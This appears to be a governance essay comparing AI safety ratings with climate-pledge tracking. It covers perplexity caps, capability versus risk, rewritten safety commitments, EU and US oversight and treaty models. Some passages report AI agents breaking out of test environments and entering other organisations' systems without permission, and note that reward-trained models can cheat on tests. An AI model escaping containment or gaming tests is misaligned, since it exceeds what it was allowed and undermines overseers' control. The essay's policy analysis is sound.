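The AI Safety Index provides a rough test of the claim about a race to the top. Six companies other than Anthropic appear in all three latest editions. Their average score rose from 1.19 in July 2025 to 1.47 in December 2025, then fell to 1.27 in July 2026. The newest edition added indicators for military use and serious incidents, which may explain some of the fall. Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI improved over the full year, while xAI lost almost half of its score.

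## What AI raters have in place of a temperature goal and a treaty

That average score of 1.27 is the AI raters' closest equivalent to the trackers' global total. The Climate Action Tracker can compare its estimate of 2.6°C with the 1.5°C in the treaty, but nobody has decided what average score would mean that AI development is safe enough. AI raters also lack most of the trackers' other tools, although some of those tools are weaker than they look.

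| | Climate trackers | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Well below 2°C, aiming for 1.5°C, with no stated probability | None with a number |
| Common unit | GtCO2e | None; OpenAI proposed perplexity in November 2026 |
| Adding up pledges | Tonnes add up, after many assumptions | Grades can be averaged, but an average is not a total risk |
| Model from pledge to outcome | Good for the climate, poor for policy after 2035 | None |
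| Access to data | Mandatory national reports and fuel statistics | Company documents, surveys and tests of released models |
| Official mandate | For the world total only | None, though regulators have their own powers |
| Consequences of a poor rating | Bad publicity, and occasional use in court | Bad publicity |

### Goals without a number

AI developers have described their aims only in general terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose human control over the future. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want every leading developer to make the same commitment. The 1992 climate convention was similarly general. Its parties set out to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate,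 and did not adopt a limit of 2°C until eighteen years later.

The number they eventually chose doesn't determine how much each country should contribute, which is why the Climate Action Tracker needs its fair-share ranges. AI raters can mostly avoid this problem. A rule against releasing a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon would apply equally to every company, so raters wouldn't need a formula based on wealth or past conduct to set each company's share. Developers would still have to agree on how much help is too much.

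### Perplexity as a common unit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the unit. He also published OpenAI's own scores. Altman and Brockman backed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

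A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

Loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 50, 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as someone guessing among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower scores are better, but nobody knows how low they can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

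Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, promise not to pass it until they could show adequate safeguards, and loosen it as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where to set the limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

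Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It can also reveal changes that a rater reading only safety frameworks would miss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

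But outsiders can't reproduce these figures, because OpenAI measured them on a private dataset from its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and that a limit on loss would be easy to game. Loss measures a model after pretraining, when the model has only learned to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well,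 to teach it to solve problems and write code.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
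| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A rater who relied on perplexity alone would have seen hardly any progress in that time.

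A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. A model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat on the test. Limiting only pretraining would be a bit like a climate treaty that covers carbon dioxide but not methane.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, and companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

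In principle, a company could easily game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because either change could have an honest purpose.

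Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods and save them up, so any company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. They would therefore restrict the development of those methods too.

The comparison between companies looks easier to fix. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan warns that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test set. Analysts could also divide the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens to remove the effect of token size.

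Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of the problem, but nobody has proposed weights for combining them, whereas climate analysts have agreed on weights for combining methane with carbon dioxide.

### Why capability isn't risk

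A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but the harm from a capable model depends heavily on who runs it and how. Suppose criminals try to use two companies' models for a serious attack:

Expected attacks = attempts × chance the safeguards fail × chance the model's help is decisive

In an invented example, criminals try 1,000 times to get help with an attack from each of two companies' models. Company F's model is stronger, and its help is decisive in 10 per cent of cases, but its safeguards fail only 1 per cent of the time, so the expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 1. Help from Company G's model is decisive in 5 per cent of cases, but its safeguards fail 20 per cent of the time, so the expected number is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 10. A capability limit would stop Company F first, although Company G's model is expected to lead to ten times as many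 attacks.

The formula leaves out harm that a model causes without a criminal's involvement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. The risk of such incidents depends on what the model can do, how the company trained it to behave and how well the company contains it. A model's hacking ability can also reduce risk when defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses.

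AI raters also have no equivalent of a climate emulator to translate a model's loss into a list of dangerous abilities. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

Limiting capability is a sensible precaution, because a model that can't help with a biological weapon is safe in that respect even if its safeguards are poor. But a rater should not use perplexity, or any other capability score, as a safety grade.

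### From separate promises to a total

If raters knew each company's chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and the chances were independent, they could combine them:

Total chance = 1 − (1 − first company's chance) × (1 − second company's chance) × …

Suppose eight companies each pose a 0.1 per cent risk and a ninth poses a 10 per cent risk. If the eight careful companies all halve their risk, the combined risk falls only from 10.7 to 10.4 per cent. An average grade for the industry might rise noticeably, while the danger would hardly change. Climate trackers don't have this problem, because a tonne of emissions cut in Denmark counts as much as a tonne cut in China.

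AI raters can't run this calculation because nobody knows the individual chances, and the raters have no model of how a written commitment changes those chances. Climate trackers have a model that estimates temperature from pledges, although it depends on assumed policies after 2035, and nobody will be able to check its estimates for 2100 for decades. AI raters have no estimate of the outcome, so they rely on their reviewers' opinions.

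### What outsiders can check

AI raters have far fewer subjects than the climate trackers. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, while the Climate Action Tracker follows 41 countries and the EU. One analyst could read all nine companies' safety frameworks in a week or two. Many of the AI criteria also need no forecast, whereas a climate tracker in 2026 can only estimate a country's 2035 emissions. An AI rater can check today whether a company has published a framework or had outsiders test a model before release, and can try to get the released model to do something it shouldn't.

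AI raters have worse access to everything else. Under the Paris Agreement, governments must report their emissions, and analysts can compare the reports with fuel statistics. AI companies mostly choose what to disclose, and even basic facts can surprise outsiders. According to one disclosure, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations, a figure Faisal describes as far below outside estimates.

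That disclosure matters for proposals that set thresholds by computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which companies would face audits and strict oversight above a set amount of computation. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of those Claude models, including some at the frontier.

Raters also can't test the models that companies keep for their own use. The lowest loss on Anthropic's curve belongs to an unreleased internal system. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside companies to verify measurements on such models.

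Six companies have already promised something similar. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an independent external auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee. A rater can easily check whether a company has done these four things. But the auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino's account of the accord mentions no requirement to publish their findings. Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not sign.

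### When a company rewrites its promise

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. The argument against it is that competitors' progress was always the most likely reason to regret a pause, so outsiders can't rely much on a promise that lapses when competitors are ahead.

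Later events make the case harder to rate. In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI systems improving themselves, as Faisal reports. It had no promise to slow down in place at the time, having withdrawn one nine months earlier. In September, OpenAI had halted training runs and tests of its strongest models when an agent broke out of its training environment, "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports.

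A rater who checks only whether companies keep their current promises will reward them for deleting the ones they haven't kept. If a company made ten promises and kept eight, it scores 80 per cent. If it then removes the other two from its policy, its score rises to 100 per cent, although its conduct hasn't changed. It is better to keep all ten in the calculation and mark two as withdrawn.

Rewriting a promise may also protect a company from public anger. In Tingley and Tomz's experiments on climate pledges, foreign criticism hurt a government that fell short of its pledge but did little harm to one that kept a pledge critics thought too weak. A company that weakens a promise it would otherwise break puts itself in the second government's position.

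A climate pledge weaker than the previous one at least conflicts with the text of the Paris Agreement, but AI developers have no such rule. Raters could supply one by archiving every version of a developer's framework, scoring the old and new versions on the same criteria, and reporting the difference separately from the grade. UNEP did something similar when it kept showing its old 1.5°C benchmark beside the new one.

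Raters should also record when the company made the change. A company that revises a safety threshold the week before a release has probably found it inconvenient. It may have learned something if it makes the revision a year before any model comes near the threshold. Anthropic's six-week delay deserves credit as conduct, but it doesn't replace the promise, since nobody outside the company can count on another delay.

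### Official powers in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has more power over AI developers than any Paris Agreement body has over a government. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. The Act requires the companies with the most capable models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

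The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

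The Commission can ask whether a company's safety measures are adequate, which Paris reviewers are not allowed to ask about a country's pledge. It can do so because the law requires the company to reduce the risks as well as describe them. A low grade from a private rater doesn't trigger such a review, but the evidence behind the grade could help start an inquiry.

The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is when several of the recent incidents occurred. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had got out of test environments. Some lawyers think the exemption covers such testing.

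The American arrangements are formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for testing models before release. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order as aiming to promote innovation and reduce burdensome regulation. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) says companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outside raters can't tell whether a company has left out a model it should have submitted. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

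Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. No country has suffered a consequence this harsh for a weak climate pledge, but the government published no criteria that a rater could apply to other companies.

The September accord added no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its reference to future "laws or regulations" is vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

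### Proposals to borrow from climate policy

Several authors have suggested an AI version of the IPCC. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to build a scientific consensus, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing AI risks. Raters badly need figures that governments have already approved, because judges and negotiators trust such figures. An AI version of the IPCC could provide them, but it could not supply the goal by itself. Governments settled on a temperature goal only after the IPCC had assessed the science for decades.

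AI experts also disagree more than climate scientists do. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) cites the first International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts recorded that some people expect society-wide harm within a few years while others think such risks are decades away. Perlo doesn't think this disagreement justifies waiting, because governments held their first climate conference in 1995, years before the evidence for human influence on the climate became overwhelming. But they needed 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose emission cuts aren't binding. Perlo therefore wants leaders to start drafting binding rules for AI now, so that a text is ready if the dangers become concrete.

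Perlo also concedes that the analogy has limits. The rivalry over AI between the United States and China involves national security more than climate talks ever did, and a few countries control most of the computing power. This concentration could make a deal easier, since fewer governments would have to agree, but either of the two leading countries could block it.

In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio makes the fullest case for copying the treaty. She admires its voluntary commitments, regular updates, reliable measurement and mutual pressure. She would add independent testing, mandatory incident reports and political bodies that could impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments, taking nuclear arms control as her model.

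The additions are the important part, and governments kept them out of the Paris Agreement. Governments that would not let reviewers call a climate target too low seem unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine a model with military uses. The best counterargument is that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted nuclear inspections because they feared each other's weapons, and governments may come to fear each other's AI too.

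Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that a binding AI treaty is possible despite competition between great powers, and cites binding treaties on carbon emissions as evidence. The Paris Agreement is weak evidence for this, because each country chooses the size of its own pledge.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging gases, is a more encouraging model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to clear scientific agreement, available substitutes and financial help for poorer countries, but warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The lack of a substitute may be the biggest difference. Refrigerator manufacturers could switch gases and still sell refrigerators, but a company that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to sell.

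The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. Under an AI agreement, developers that refused inspection could similarly lose access to advanced chips or large markets. The EU can already remove a model from its own market, but this only affects companies that want to sell there.
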